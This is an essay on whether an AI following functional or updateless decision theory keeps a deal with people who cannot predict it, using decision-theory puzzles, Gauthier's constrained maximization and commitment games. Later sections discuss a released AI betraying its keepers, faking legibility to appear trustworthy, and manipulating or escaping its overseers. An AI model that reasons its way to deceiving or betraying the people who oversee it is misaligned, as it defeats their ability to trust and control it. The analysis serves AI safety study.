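# Whether an AI following functional decision theory keeps deals with people who cannot predict it

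## Why a functional decision theorist pays a partner who can predict it

Functional decision theory (FDT) is a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) proposed as a rival to the two theories philosophers most often defend. An agent that follows FDT will sometimes pay a debt that nobody can force it to pay, reasoning that the other side kept its part of the deal only because it foresaw the payment. This reasoning assumes that the other side has some ability to predict the agent, and people who deal with an advanced AI may have very little.

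Suppose a laboratory has built an AI that could grow into a superintelligence, a system far more capable than any person, but can still switch it off. The AI does not care what people want, but it offers to hand over half of everything it later gains if the laboratory releases it. Soares (2022), in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*, discusses a similar bargain with an AI that wants only to make paperclips. *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, describes a situation in which both sides would want such a bargain. A reckless competitor is two months from finishing a second AI, which would destroy both humanity and the first AI. The laboratory and the first AI would both be better off if they made a deal and the AI kept it.

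The people at the laboratory cannot tell whether the AI would keep the deal. It might pay, or it might decide, once it has power, that the promise was foolish. They release it anyway. Years later it controls the resources, nobody can punish it, and paying would mean giving up half of what it has. Does it then have any reason to pay? In what follows, "the partner" means the party that performs first and relies on the promise, which here is the laboratory.

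### The traveller in town

The reason FDT might supply comes from an older and simpler story called Parfit's hitchhiker, after the philosopher Derek Parfit. A traveller is dying in the desert. A driver offers a lift to the city if the traveller agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine on arrival and give it to her. She cannot enforce this once they arrive, but she can detect lies with 99 per cent accuracy. Yudkowsky and Soares assign dying in the desert a value of minus $1,000,000, using dollars to measure how much the traveller values each outcome.

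The traveller promises to pay, the driver detects no lie, and they reach the city. The traveller, now safe at the cash machine, has to decide whether to hand over the money.

An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) compares what each available act would cause. Paying cannot cause the rescue, because the rescue has already happened. The agent would only lose $1,000 by paying, so it does not pay.

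An agent that follows evidential decision theory (EDT) chooses the act that it would be best to learn it had chosen. It calculates the expected value of each act given that act and everything observed so far. It is less obvious that this agent also walks away without paying, because drivers rescue the people who pay, and EDT is known for basing choices on such correlations. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both the opaque box and a transparent box that holds $1,000. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she predicted that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She has since gone away.

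An evidential theorist takes only the opaque box, because doing so is strong evidence that the million is there. On that evidence, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking one box and $11,000 for taking both. A causal theorist takes both, because the choice cannot change what is in the opaque box and the second box adds $1,000 either way.

The evidential theorist's argument works only while the contents of the boxes are hidden. In a variant by Gary Drescher, both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the large one only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. An evidential theorist who sees the million learns nothing more about it from her own choice. Taking both boxes gets her $1,001,000 and taking only the large one gets her $1,000,000, so she takes both. The traveller in town is in the same position. In the desert, learning that they would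 later pay would have been strong evidence of getting a lift. In town the traveller has already had the lift, so paying is evidence only of being $1,000 poorer.

If either theorist can work out that they would not pay once in the city, they cannot sincerely promise to pay, and the driver detects the lie and leaves them in the desert. Either would gladly have signed a binding contract beforehand if offered one. An evidential theorist facing the transparent boxes would even pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing what is inside.

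A functional decision theorist pays the driver, with no contract, and leaves the $1,000 in the box.

### Subjunctive dependence

Two events can be connected even if neither causes the other. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both working out 6288 + 1048. The calculators may differ in design, and neither affects the other. Still, anyone who sees 7336 on one can be fairly sure that the other shows it too, because both compute the same function. Yudkowsky and Soares say that when two physical systems compute the same function, their behaviour subjunctively depends on that function.

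In the desert, the driver judges whether the promise is sincere by modelling how the traveller will decide at the cash machine. If the model is good, the driver's prediction matches the decision the traveller makes some hours later, for the same reason that the calculators agree. So when a functional decision theorist imagines deciding differently, it also imagines that the driver predicted differently, without believing that signals travel back in time.

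Mere correlation is not enough. If a calculator in Paris and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, changing the Paris one to green would not change the one in Tokyo. Levinstein and Soares make the same point about predictors in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, a companion paper written for philosophers. They suppose that 99 per cent of blue-eyed people take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, and that the predictor looks only at eye colour. A blue-eyed agent who knows this takes both boxes, even if she follows FDT, because the predictor, who may have an excellent record, would have made the same forecast whatever she decided.

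Real predictors make mistakes and real agents are not perfectly regular, but Yudkowsky and Soares hold that this leaves the interdependence "weakened, but not eliminated". Even if a cosmic ray might strike one of the calculators and change its display, a reading from one would still be good evidence about the other. So FDT does not require a perfect predictor. The accuracy it requires depends on the stakes, and is low for stakes like the hitchhiker's.

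### The choice rule

In words, FDT directs an agent to ask what would follow if its decision procedure, faced with its present situation, produced one output or another, and to produce the output with the best expected result. Everything that subjunctively depends on the output varies along with it. Everything else stays fixed. Yudkowsky and Soares write the rule as follows:

FDT(P, G, x) = argmaxₐ E[ V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) ]

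Here x is what the agent has observed, P is its set of probabilities, and G is a graph that records logical and causal dependence. V is the value of the outcome and E its expectation. The operator "do", from Judea Pearl's work on causality, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it in the graph, and leaves the rest unchanged. "Argmax" picks out the action a with the highest resulting expectation. The rule for CDT is almost the same. Levinstein and Soares summarize the difference with the slogan "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action", meaning that an FDT agent sets the variable for the output of the procedure that controls the act, while a causal theorist sets the variable for the physical act.

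With the hitchhiker's numbers, and a driver who is right 99 per cent of the time about both payers and refusers, the traveller pays because paying has the lower expected loss. If the procedure's output in town is "pay", the traveller has a 99 per cent chance of a lift that costs $1,000 and a 1 per cent chance of death, for an expected loss of $10,990. If the output is "refuse", the traveller has a 1 per cent chance of a free lift and a 99 per cent chance of death, for an expected loss of $990,000.

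The traveller's calculation still includes the desert, which can look like a mistake because the traveller already knows they are in town. A causal or evidential theorist would update on the observation "I am in town" and discard every possibility that conflicts with it. An FDT agent instead uses the observation to identify which output it is choosing, namely what its procedure returns on finding itself in town. The driver's model computed that same output in the desert, so when the agent imagines refusing, it imagines that, with 99 per cent probability, it never reached the city. *Operationalizing FDT*, a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, states more bluntly that being in town depends on the traveller's algorithm, and that without a prior commitment the traveller pays only if the calculation leaves out the observation of being in town.

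Yudkowsky and Soares analyze the transparent boxes problem in the same way and regard it as equivalent to the hitchhiker's. They consider an agent who sees that both boxes are full, and who would take whatever there was if the large box were empty. They calculate that this agent's expected value is about $990,000 for leaving the $1,000 and about $11,000 for taking it.

Causal theorists argue that if the driver's decision is held fixed, a traveller who refuses to pay always ends up $1,000 richer than one who pays. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that this is like imagining a sound calculator displaying a different number for the same sum. They also accept that every method of imagining alternatives has its own version of the argument, so the argument cannot settle which method is right. They base their case on results, since agents who would refuse to pay in town seldom get there. Some causal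 theorists reply that such problems reward irrational people. Others, including the philosopher James Joyce, accept that it can be rational to bind oneself in advance to an act that would be irrational for an unbound agent. That dispute is still open. There is also no general method for drawing the logical part of the graph G, a gap that Yudkowsky and Soares admit and that the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz criticises in *On Functional Decision Theory*. But if the reason to favour FDT is its results, it matters how they come about, and the functional theorist does better in the desert because this driver leaves behind travellers who would refuse to pay.

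### Choosing a policy in advance

Updateless decision theory (UDT) reaches the same verdict more directly. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, first described it in August 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Dai asked what an AI with access to its own source code should output for a given input, and proposed that it trace the consequences of each output through every program that might contain the AI. The AI never discards the possibilities that its input has ruled out. The forum's reference entry, *Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the definition now in use, which is that the best agent is the one with the best policy (a complete mapping from observations to actions), as judged by the beliefs the agent held before it made those observations.

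AlephNeil's forum post *What is Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory?* (2010) gives the hitchhiker a utility of 0 for staying in the desert, 10 for reaching safety without paying, and 9 for reaching safety and paying. An agent who updates on being in town compares 9 with 10 and keeps the money. An updateless agent instead compares policies from the starting point. If the driver is never wrong, a policy of paying yields 9 and a policy of refusing yields 0, so the agent adopts the policy of paying and carries it out in town.

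This difference matters most for an agent that has already received its side of a bargain. The released AI in the opening example knows that the laboratory let it out. If it updates on that fact, it treats the laboratory's decision as fixed, and keeping its side of the deal is a pure loss. If it judges policies from its prior instead, it still gives weight to the possibility that the laboratory would have kept it locked up, even though that did not happen.

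Dai's own example is more extreme, because the agent pays and gets nothing in return. Omega, an imaginary and highly reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On heads, it asks the agent for $100. On tails, it gives the agent $10,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid on heads. In Dai's program, the agent starts with $100. If Omega always predicts correctly, an agent whose policy is to pay ends up with $5,050 on average, compared with $100 for one that refuses. An updateless agent that has just seen heads pays the $100, although it knows it won't receive the $10,000. Causal and evidential theorists refuse at that point, though they concede that they would have liked to agree in advance to pay.

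The first version of UDT chose each action separately, a fault that Dai corrected in 2010. Suppose an agent sees the result of a coin toss and must name either $10 or $20. It receives the amount it names only if it would have named the same amount had the coin landed the other way. An agent that chooses its answer to heads on its own may settle on $10 because it expects that it would have named $10 after tails. An agent that chooses its whole policy at once always gets $20. Yudkowsky and Soares also prefer a version of FDT that selects policies, though they note that this makes no difference to the problems in their paper.

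FDT and UDT still differ on how an agent should reason about what its procedure might have output. Dai favours a method closer to evidential theory, while Yudkowsky and Soares favour one modelled on causal graphs. This difference does not affect the hitchhiker case, and writers often group FDT, UDT and their relatives as logical decision theories (LDT).

### Reputation, punishment and honesty

People mostly keep promises for other reasons. An agent that cares about its reputation keeps a deal because later partners will be watching, so it loses this reason when no later deals matter. An agent that fears punishment keeps a deal to avoid the penalty, but people would have no way to punish a superintelligence, as *If Anyone Builds It* points out. An agent that values honesty keeps a deal because it gave its word. In *Honorable AI*, a writer named Kaarel imagines an AI like this. It never lies,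 so it agrees to a deal only once it has made itself into an agent that will carry the deal out.

The hitchhiker's reason for paying is separate from these. Even a traveller who will never see the driver again, is in no danger from her and has no scruples about lying does better by being someone who pays.

### The premise about the partner

Soares tells a parable to show what happens when the prediction is missing. An entity named Omicron sets out two boxes, one containing $1,000,000 and the other $1,000. It tells an agent that it has already decided whether to fill the first box, and that the agent may take either or both. The amounts are the same as in Newcomb's problem, and the agent has just as little control over the boxes. But an agent that follows a logical decision theory takes both, because Omicron filled the first box without regard to what the agent would do, which leaves no connection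 for the agent's decision procedure to exploit.

The hitchhiker's story changes in the same way if the driver gives a lift to everyone she meets. With AlephNeil's utilities, the policy of paying still yields 9, but the policy of refusing now yields 10. Refusing is better whether the traveller updates on being in town or reasons from the prior, because a refuser still reaches the city. An FDT or UDT traveller who knows that the driver takes everyone therefore keeps the money.

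So the argument for keeping the deal assumes that the partner's choice depended on what the agent would do. The driver would probably have driven on if the traveller had been going to refuse to pay in town. Soares applies the same condition to the boxed AI, which gains nothing by keeping the deal unless the decision to let it out depended on what it would later do with the universe. The hitchhiker story includes this premise, since the driver can detect lies, but the laboratory case does not. Whether the people in the laboratory would have kept the AI locked up if it had been going to keep everything depends on how they made their decision and what they could see.

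## How well the partner must be able to read the AI

Whether an AI does better by keeping its deal depends on how much it gives up by keeping it, and on how much more likely the partner is to accept a deal from an AI that would keep its word than from one that would not. Let V be what the AI gains if the partner accepts, compared with no deal, and let c be what the AI later gives up if it keeps its side. When the AI in the laboratory promises half of everything it gains, c is half of V. The partner's acceptance rates are a_K, the probability that the partner accepts given that the AI would keep the deal, and a_B, the probability that the partner accepts given that the AI would break it.

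An AI that would keep the deal gets V − c with probability a_K, and otherwise nothing. An AI that would break it gets the whole of V with probability a_B. Keeping is therefore the better policy if and only if

a_K(V − c) > a_B V.

Dividing both sides by a_K V turns this into

a_B / a_K < 1 − c/V.

The left side is a breaker's chance of getting the deal divided by a keeper's chance. The right side is the share of the gain that the AI has left after paying. So an AI that promised half of the gain has a reason to pay if being a breaker would have made it less than half as likely to be released. An agent that follows FDT or UDT still makes this comparison after its release, because it does not treat the partner's decision as fixed.

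### Three promises

Suppose the partner is equally good at recognizing keepers and breakers. It judges each correctly with probability r, and it deals only with those it judges to be keepers. Then a_K is r and a_B is 1 − r, and the condition becomes

r > 1 / (2 − c/V).

In Parfit's hitchhiker, the traveller pays $1,000 for a rescue worth $1,000,000, or 0.1 per cent of the gain (c/V = 0.001). The driver therefore needs to be right only 50.025 per cent of the time, barely better than a coin toss. An AI that promises half of its gain has a reason to pay only if the partner is right more than 66.7 per cent of the time. If it promises 1 per cent of its gain, the threshold falls to 50.3 per cent.

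By the same formula, a partner who predicts the AI with accuracy r can expect it to have a reason to keep promises of up to 2 − 1/r times the gain.

| Partner's accuracy | Largest share of the gain worth paying |
|---|---|
| 51% | 3.9% |
| 55% | 18.2% |
| 60% | 33.3% |
| 75% | 66.7% |
| 90% | 88.9% |
| 99% | 99.0% |

A partner who reads the AI badly can still make a deal that the AI has a reason to keep, as long as the partner asks for little. With a driver who is right 99 per cent of the time, the traveller would have a reason to pay almost $990,000.

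The loss c is measured in what the AI cares about, which may not be resources. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible would lose about half of them by giving away half the resources. An AI with diminishing returns would lose less by keeping the same promise. If it values resources in proportion to their square root, giving away half means losing only 29 per cent of V, and the threshold drops from 66.7 to 58.6 per cent.

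In Newcomb's problem with the usual prizes, the threshold is 50.05 per cent, slightly higher than the hitchhiker's even though the sums of money are the same. It is higher because an agent who takes only the opaque box always gives up the $1,000, while the traveller pays only if rescued. At accuracies close to one half, the traveller's expected cost is therefore about half as large, and the driver's accuracy needs to exceed 50 per cent by only about half as much. The gap between the thresholds widens as the smaller sum grows relative to the larger. If the transparent box held half as much as the opaque one, the predictor would have to be right 75 per cent of the time, compared with 66.7 per cent for the driver if the traveller owed half the value of the rescue.

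In the version with two transparent boxes, an agent who finds the large box empty takes the $1,000. The agent therefore gives up money only when the large box is full, and the accuracy threshold is the same as in the hitchhiker problem. This fits Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that the two problems are equivalent.

### An accurate partner who makes no difference

These thresholds assume that the partner's accuracy comes from telling keepers and breakers apart, but a partner can have an excellent record without being able to distinguish them.

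Suppose 90 of a laboratory's 100 AIs would keep their word, and the laboratory releases all 100. Its predictions are right 90 per cent of the time. If accuracy were enough, then according to the table its AIs would have reason to give up as much as 88.9 per cent of what they gain to keep their word. But the laboratory releases breakers as readily as keepers, so a_K and a_B are both 1. The condition becomes 1 < 1 − c/V, which is false whenever keeping the promise means giving anything up. The laboratory would have released each of the 90 keepers even if it had been a breaker, and that AI would then have kept everything it gained.

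Another laboratory releases 60 per cent of keepers and 50 per cent of breakers. It would be right about only 59 of the same 100 AIs, on average. Yet it releases breakers only 5/6 as often as keepers, so an AI does better by keeping any promise that takes away less than a sixth of its gain from the deal. This laboratory has some sensitivity, meaning that its choice changes with what the AI would later do.

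The ratio of the two rates matters more here than the difference between them. A very cautious laboratory might release 2 per cent of keepers and 0.5 per cent of breakers. The difference is only 1.5 percentage points, but a keeper is four times as likely to be released, so keeping a promise is worthwhile if the AI gives up less than three quarters of the gain from release by doing so. A laboratory can therefore be cautious about everyone without weakening an AI's reason to keep its word, as long as it is even more cautious about breakers.

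Rates taken from a laboratory's record can also mislead. Suppose one company builds 100 AIs, of which 90 would keep a deal, and another builds 100, of which 10 would. A laboratory releases every AI from the first company and none from the second. It therefore releases 90 per cent of the keepers and 10 per cent of the breakers, and it is right about 90 per cent of the 200 AIs. These rates make the laboratory seem sensitive as well as accurate, but it checks only the maker's name, like the predictor in the last section who looks only at eye colour. It would release an AI from the first company even if that AI were a breaker.

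A functional decision theorist therefore needs a_K and a_B to describe what the partner would do with this particular AI if its decision procedure gave one output or the other. Statistics over many AIs are evidence about those probabilities but can differ from them. An evidential theorist who had not yet learned of the release might use the statistics directly.

### Gauthier's egoists

The philosopher David Gauthier worked on much the same problem about people decades before FDT. He asked whether someone who cares only about their own interests has a reason to keep an agreement once the other side has done its part.

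In *The Incompleat Egoist*, Gauthier (1983) distinguished parametric choice, in which a person treats her surroundings as fixed, from strategic choice, in which she faces others who are adapting their choices to hers. In his example, Jane wants to go to a party only if Brian stays away. In one version, Brian will go unless his father needs him to deliver pizza, which has nothing to do with Jane, so she just estimates the odds. In the other, Brian wants to go only if Jane will be there, so each has to anticipate the other. Gauthier argued that plain self-interest works as a guide to parametric choice but is self-defeating in strategic choice, where egoists end up further from their own goals than some people who are not egoists.

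A laboratory that releases every AI is like Brian with the pizza. The AI cannot influence the laboratory's choice, and nothing in Gauthier's argument against egoism applies here.

David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986) contrasts two dispositions. A straightforward maximizer always does what best serves its interests at that moment. A constrained maximizer does its part in a fair and mutually beneficial arrangement if it expects the others to do theirs, and otherwise acts like a straightforward maximizer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* presents the choice between these dispositions as a game. Two constrained maximizers cooperate and get 2 each, while any other pair fails to cooperate and gets 1 each. Being a constrained maximizer is therefore never worse, and it is better when the partner is one too.

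That result assumes that each side can see the other's disposition. *Straight Versus Constrained Maximization*, by Sobel, examines two competing arguments that Gauthier considered about such transparent agents. The first, which Gauthier rejected, favours the straightforward maximizer. It takes the probability that others will cooperate as fixed, and whatever that probability is, an agent free to defect does at least as well as one who is not. In the second, which Gauthier endorsed, the probability depends on the agent's own disposition, because others will not cooperate with someone they recognize as a straightforward maximizer. In terms of acceptance rates, the first argument assumes that a_K equals a_B.

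### Translucency and Gauthier's inequality

People are not transparent, but an early version of Gauthier's argument assumed they were. Uzan-Milofsky (2006), in *David Gauthier's Contractarian Moral Theory*, recounts that Derek Parfit noticed this assumption and that Gauthier responded with the idea of translucency. Others can read a translucent agent's disposition better than chance but not with certainty, and they cannot read an opaque agent's disposition at all.

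Gauthier then had to work out how translucent people must be for constraint to benefit them. Let p be the probability that two constrained maximizers who meet recognize each other and cooperate. Let q be the probability that a constrained maximizer who meets a straightforward maximizer fails to recognize it but is itself recognized, so that the constrained maximizer cooperates and the straightforward one defects. Let h be the share of constrained maximizers in the population. Gauthier assigns a value of 1 to exploiting someone, 0 to being exploited, m to mutual cooperation and n to mutual non-cooperation, where 0 < n < m < 1.

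Everyone starts from n, the value of getting by without cooperation. With probability hp, a constrained maximizer meets another, they recognize each other, and it gains m − n. With probability (1 − h)q it meets a straightforward maximizer who exploits it, and it loses n. Its expected value is

n + hp(m − n) − (1 − h)qn.

A straightforward maximizer gains only by exploiting, which it manages with probability hq. Its expected value is

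n + hq(1 − n).

Constraint pays if the first expression is larger than the other, and rearranging gives

p/q > (1 − n)/(m − n) + (1 − h)n / [h(m − n)].

If n = 1/3, m = 2/3 and the population is split evenly between the two dispositions, the right side is 2 + 1 = 3. Constrained maximizers must then be more than three times as likely to recognize each other as to be fooled by an exploiter. If p is 0.6, for example, q must be below 0.2. At exactly 0.2, both dispositions have an expected utility of 0.4. If nine in ten people are constrained maximizers, p/q only has to exceed about 2.1, but if one in ten is, it has to exceed 11. This matches Uzan-Milofsky's report of the book, where the ratio can be smaller when constrained maximizers are common because they can tolerate some losses.

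The AI's condition is a special case of this one. The second term on the right covers the risk that someone exploits a constrained maximizer. An AI whose partner performs first does not face that risk, so the term is zero, as it also is when h is 1. The condition then becomes p/q > (1 − n)/(m − n). Here 1 − n is the gain from taking the benefit and giving nothing back, which is V, and m − n is the gain after doing one's part, which is V − c. With p as a_K and q as a_B, this is the inequality from the beginning of the section. In the numerical example the ratio has to exceed 2, the same threshold as for an AI that has promised half.

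In an earlier paper, Gauthier argued that the constrained maximizer does better because it has some chance of making and carrying out an agreement, while the straightforward maximizer has none. *A Multi-Stage Game Model of Morals by Agreement* (1996) corrects this by requiring that the chance be large enough to outweigh the losses from exploitation. If being exploited is worth 0, the probability of detecting a straightforward maximizer, multiplied by the value of cooperation, must exceed the value of mutual defection. With the numbers above, detection has to work more than half the time.

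The same article adds that everyone must know how good everyone else is at detecting dispositions, a requirement Gauthier left out. This also applies in the laboratory, because an AI decides by its own estimate of a_K and a_B. Even an excellent instrument for reading its intentions gives it no reason to keep the deal if it believes the instrument does not work.

Critics have also doubted the model itself. Uzan-Milofsky points out that Gauthier explains in detail what a skill at spotting dispositions would do, but says little about whether people have it or how they would acquire it. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, adds that agents may exploit each other by accident, and argues that even the improved model covers only a single actor joining a population of simple rule-followers. This seriously limits a theory of how a whole society of rational people could come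 to cooperate. It matters less for one AI facing one laboratory, because the AI can take the laboratory's acceptance rates as given.

### From a good disposition to a good act

Even if being a constrained maximizer benefits an agent overall, the agent may wonder why it should keep a deal once it has received its benefit. Gauthier answered that if a disposition is rational to have, the acts that express it are rational too. In his view, a rational agent can reflect on its own standard for making decisions and change it. It chooses the disposition that maximizes its utility, and that choice justifies the individual acts.

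Parfit objected with a story about a robber who threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily irrational, so that threats no longer move him and the robber has nothing to gain by making them. Taking the drug is rational, but what the man does under its influence is still irrational. MacIntosh similarly argues in *Two Gauthiers?* that a disposition might cause an agent to behave morally without making that behaviour rational. MacIntosh considers instead whether the agent has really changed its preferences, in which case keeping the agreement would be what it now wants to do.

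In later work, from 1994, Gauthier narrowed his claim by asking whether an agent that carries out its plan can still expect to do better than if it had never adopted the plan. A traveller who pays the driver passes this test, because without the plan to pay, the traveller would have died in the desert. A country that threatened nuclear retaliation and failed to deter an attack does not pass, because carrying out the threat leaves it worse off than if it had never made one. So Gauthier could defend keeping promises without defending carrying out failed threats. Yudkowsky and Soares list this work among the ideas that resemble FDT.

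The result of Gauthier's revised test again depends on the partner. If a laboratory would have released an AI whatever it planned to do, the AI does worse by keeping its promise than if it had never planned to keep it. Under the revised test, it then has no reason to keep the promise, however good its disposition to do so looked in advance.

FDT directly assesses the act of paying, so it does not need to infer that the act is rational from the rationality of the disposition, which is the step Parfit attacked. FDT's defenders and causal theorists still disagree about whether to hold the driver's prediction fixed.

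Peter Danielson, a philosopher who tested Gauthier's ideas with small computer programs that played against each other, objected that constrained maximizers are too generous. They cooperate with anyone they expect to cooperate, even someone who would cooperate regardless. Danielson proposed a "reciprocal cooperator", which cooperates only when its cooperation is needed to secure the other's. It does as well as a constrained maximizer against other careful players and better against unconditional cooperators, whom it exploits. The objection that exploiting trusting people is unfair appeals to morality, which Gauthier had set out to derive from self-interest. An AI that follows the inequality above behaves like Danielson's player.

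Geoffrey Sayre-McCord raised the problem that if people reward those who seem trustworthy, a good enough deceiver has less reason to become trustworthy. Skilful pretence raises a_B. Suppose a laboratory would release 90 per cent of keepers and 10 per cent of breakers that don't pretend to be keepers. If breakers that do pretend are released 80 per cent of the time, an AI does better as a keeper only when keeping the promise would take away less than a ninth of what it gains from release.

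### When a little noise destroys a commitment

Economists have studied a related problem in competition between firms. A firm that moves first can often gain by committing itself, for instance by building a large factory that leads a rival to stay small. In 1995 Kyle Bagwell showed that even a slight error in the rival's observation of the first move can remove this advantage. If any observation could follow any move, then in a broad class of games the equilibria in which nobody randomizes are the same as if the rival had observed nothing.

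To see why, suppose the AI can make itself a keeper or a breaker before the laboratory examines it, and that the examination is right 99 per cent of the time. The AI has promised half of its gain. The laboratory gains 1 by releasing a keeper and loses 1 by releasing a breaker.

Suppose both sides are certain that the AI will make itself a keeper. If the examination comes back "breaker", the laboratory will attribute the result to the 1 per cent error rate and release the AI anyway. But an AI that foresees this has no reason to become a keeper, because it will be released either way. If neither side randomizes, the only stable outcome is that the AI would break the deal and the laboratory never releases it, even though the examination is almost perfect.

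A confident partner has stopped using what it can see. Its instruments still distinguish keepers from breakers, while its decisions no longer do.

Eric van Damme and Sjaak Hurkens showed in 1997 that the result is less bleak than it looked. Such games also have an equilibrium with some randomizing that comes close to the original commitment outcome when the noise is small. In the laboratory's case, the AI makes itself a keeper 99 per cent of the time, and the remaining 1 per cent chance of a breaker gives the laboratory a reason to act on the examination result. The laboratory releases every AI that passes and about 49 per cent of those that fail. A failed result is equally likely to come from a keeper or a breaker, so the laboratory is indifferent between releasing that AI and holding it. A keeper gets out about 99.5 per cent of the time and a breaker about 49.7 per cent. The breaker's chance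 is half the keeper's, which makes the AI indifferent between being one or the other.

Giovanni Maggi argued in 1999 that commitment can recover some of its value when the first mover has private information that affects its choice. The laboratory has a reason to take the examination seriously if some AIs have their own reasons to become breakers and it does not know which ones. Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller tested Bagwell's prediction in an experiment published in 2000, using signals of varying quality, and found no support for it among experienced players.

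The laboratory could also avoid the problem by committing in advance to reject every AI that fails. It would then accept 99 per cent of keepers and 1 per cent of other AIs, which would give the AI a strong reason to become a keeper. But almost every time an AI failed, the laboratory would believe it to be trustworthy and be tempted to accept it anyway.

### Translucent players

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Rafael Pass also use Gauthier's word in their general theory of games with "translucent" players. Standard game theory treats players as opaque, meaning that if one player switches strategy, the others' strategies stay the same. In Halpern and Pass's theory, a player can believe that if she switched, the others might notice and switch too.

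In a one-off prisoner's dilemma, each of two players can pay a cost c to give the other a larger benefit b. One player thinks the other will cooperate with probability β. She also thinks that if she decided to defect, the other would detect this with probability α and defect in return. Cooperating is worth βb − c to her, and defecting is worth (1 − α)βb, so she does better by cooperating if αβb > c. If the benefit is three times the cost and she is 90 per cent sure the other will cooperate, she must think the other would have more than about a 37 per cent chance of detecting her decision to defect.

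In the AI's deal the condition is simpler, because the AI pays only if the partner has already performed. Let α now be the probability that a partner who would trust the AI as a keeper would reject it as a breaker. Then a_B is (1 − α)a_K, and the AI does better by keeping the deal if α is greater than c/V. The partner must therefore reject more than half of the breakers it would have trusted as keepers if the AI promised half of V, but just over one in a hundred is enough if the AI promised 1 per cent.

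Halpern and Pass also asked which strategies rational players might use if they believe everyone would remain rational even after a switch. They proved that these assumptions rule out far fewer strategies than standard theory does. A strategy is removed only if its best result is worse than some other strategy's worst result, and the test is then repeated on the strategies that remain. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best result of cooperating is b − c, which is greater than 0, the worst result of defecting, so cooperation survives. Defection also survives. Rational players who are translucent can therefore do either, depending on how likely they think their intentions are to show.

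## The view that the reason lapses when the partner is only guessing

Soares and Yudkowsky developed FDT, but they do not expect an AI that follows it to keep a promise to the people who released it. Soares wrote *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things* for readers who hoped otherwise, some of whom thought that an AI interested only in paperclips would leave humanity a few stars or galaxies for game-theoretic reasons. In Soares's view, an agent that follows a logical decision theory cooperates only to get more of what it wants, and it takes both of Omicron's boxes for the same reason.

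Soares also doubts that a bargain would ever happen. A superintelligence would probably manipulate its keepers or break out, and if it did not, some bureaucracy would release it because a competitor was close behind. Like Omicron, an organisation that is bound to release its AI acts without regard to the AI's plans. To discuss promises, Soares has to assume that one person controls the AI's release and that the AI cannot hack or manipulate that person.

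### Looking back after the release

This keeper studies the AI but understands only part of it. That part seems to follow a logical decision theory, so the keeper puts the chance that the AI will keep the deal at 50 per cent. The keeper lets the AI out because a 50 per cent chance of half the universe is a quarter of the universe on average, which is better than the keeper expects from the next AI that someone builds.

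In Soares's story, long after the deal, the AI has gathered its resources and is about to turn them into paperclips. It considers whether the keeper would have acted differently if the AI had been going to betray the deal. It finds that the keeper was guessing and would have guessed the same either way. Plenty of treacherous AIs would have looked just as promising and got out by the same reasoning. This AI loses nothing by betraying the deal, and doing so doubles its paperclips. In the terms of the last section, a_K equals a_B, so even the smallest promise is not worth keeping.

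The keeper mistakenly treats the 50 per cent as fixed, like a chance of rain. If the keeper releases every AI that looks this way, an AI that would pay only to secure its release has no reason to pay, so the true chance that it will pay is near zero. The estimate could still be right if half of these AIs had some other reason to pay, such as honesty, but Soares and Yudkowsky do not expect that.

Soares grants that an AI has an incentive to make its mind legible if the keeper would otherwise leave it locked up. But it has a stronger incentive to look legible while remaining free to betray the deal. The keeper therefore has to understand the AI well enough to see that it could not be an impostor. Soares thinks nobody can do this with an AI that consists of a huge collection of uninterpretable numbers, because a treacherous AI could make every argument for its good faith that an honest one could.

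### One program, two possible outputs

Soares agrees that people are probably at least slightly better than chance at telling good AIs from bad ones. If someone drew programs at random from those that humanity might plausibly build first, and showed them to people the programs could not manipulate, those people would approve of the aligned ones more often. But that compares different programs, and the released AI is deciding what to do as one particular program. Soares gives it the serial number 6098723094 and asks whether the decision to release it depended on whether it would keep its side of the deal.

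To answer this, we hold the AI's code fixed and ask whether the keeper would still have released the AI if the same code had led to betrayal. Taken literally, this is strange to suppose, because a given program in a given situation produces only one output. If the code in fact leads to payment, "this code leads to betrayal" is false in the way a wrong sum is. FDT requires the agent to suppose it anyway, as with the two calculators.

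Suppose a keeper works out from the code what the AI will do with the universe, and so releases the AI. If the output had been different, the keeper would have reached a different conclusion and left the AI in its box. A keeper who checked only the maker's name, like the laboratory in the last section, would have released the AI either way.

These two cases are easy because one keeper traced the decision and the other never looked at it. Intermediate cases are harder because FDT still lacks a general method for drawing the logical part of its graph.

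### The car dealer and the mechanics

On the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the AI to a used-car dealer. A working car is worth $10,000 to the buyer and a broken one is worth nothing. The dealer, who knows which cars work, asks $8,000 for one and insists that it works. A buyer who cannot tell working cars from broken ones should pay only if the chance that this one works is above 80 per cent.

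Yudkowsky and Soares imagine car dealers who are cleverer than their customers and can see which of them know about cars. An ordinary buyer could try to estimate the proportion of honest dealers if some were always honest and the rest never were, but these dealers sell working cars to mechanics and broken ones to everyone else. Many satisfied mechanics are therefore no reassurance to the ordinary buyer. Collecting more promises or concluding that there is no alternative to buying doesn't help either, so the buyer has to learn to tell a good car from a bad one.

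They expect a superintelligence to behave like this dealer. It would keep deals with partners who can tell who will keep a deal and who will break it, and it would break deals with humans, who cannot.

The obstacle would therefore remain even if the AI could make a perfectly binding commitment, because the people at the laboratory would not know whether it had done so, or whether it was lying or mistaken about itself. If they refuse the deal for that reason, both they and an AI that has bound itself lose out, just as dishonest car dealers make it harder for honest ones to sell cars. If they accept without knowing, the AI did not need to bind itself.

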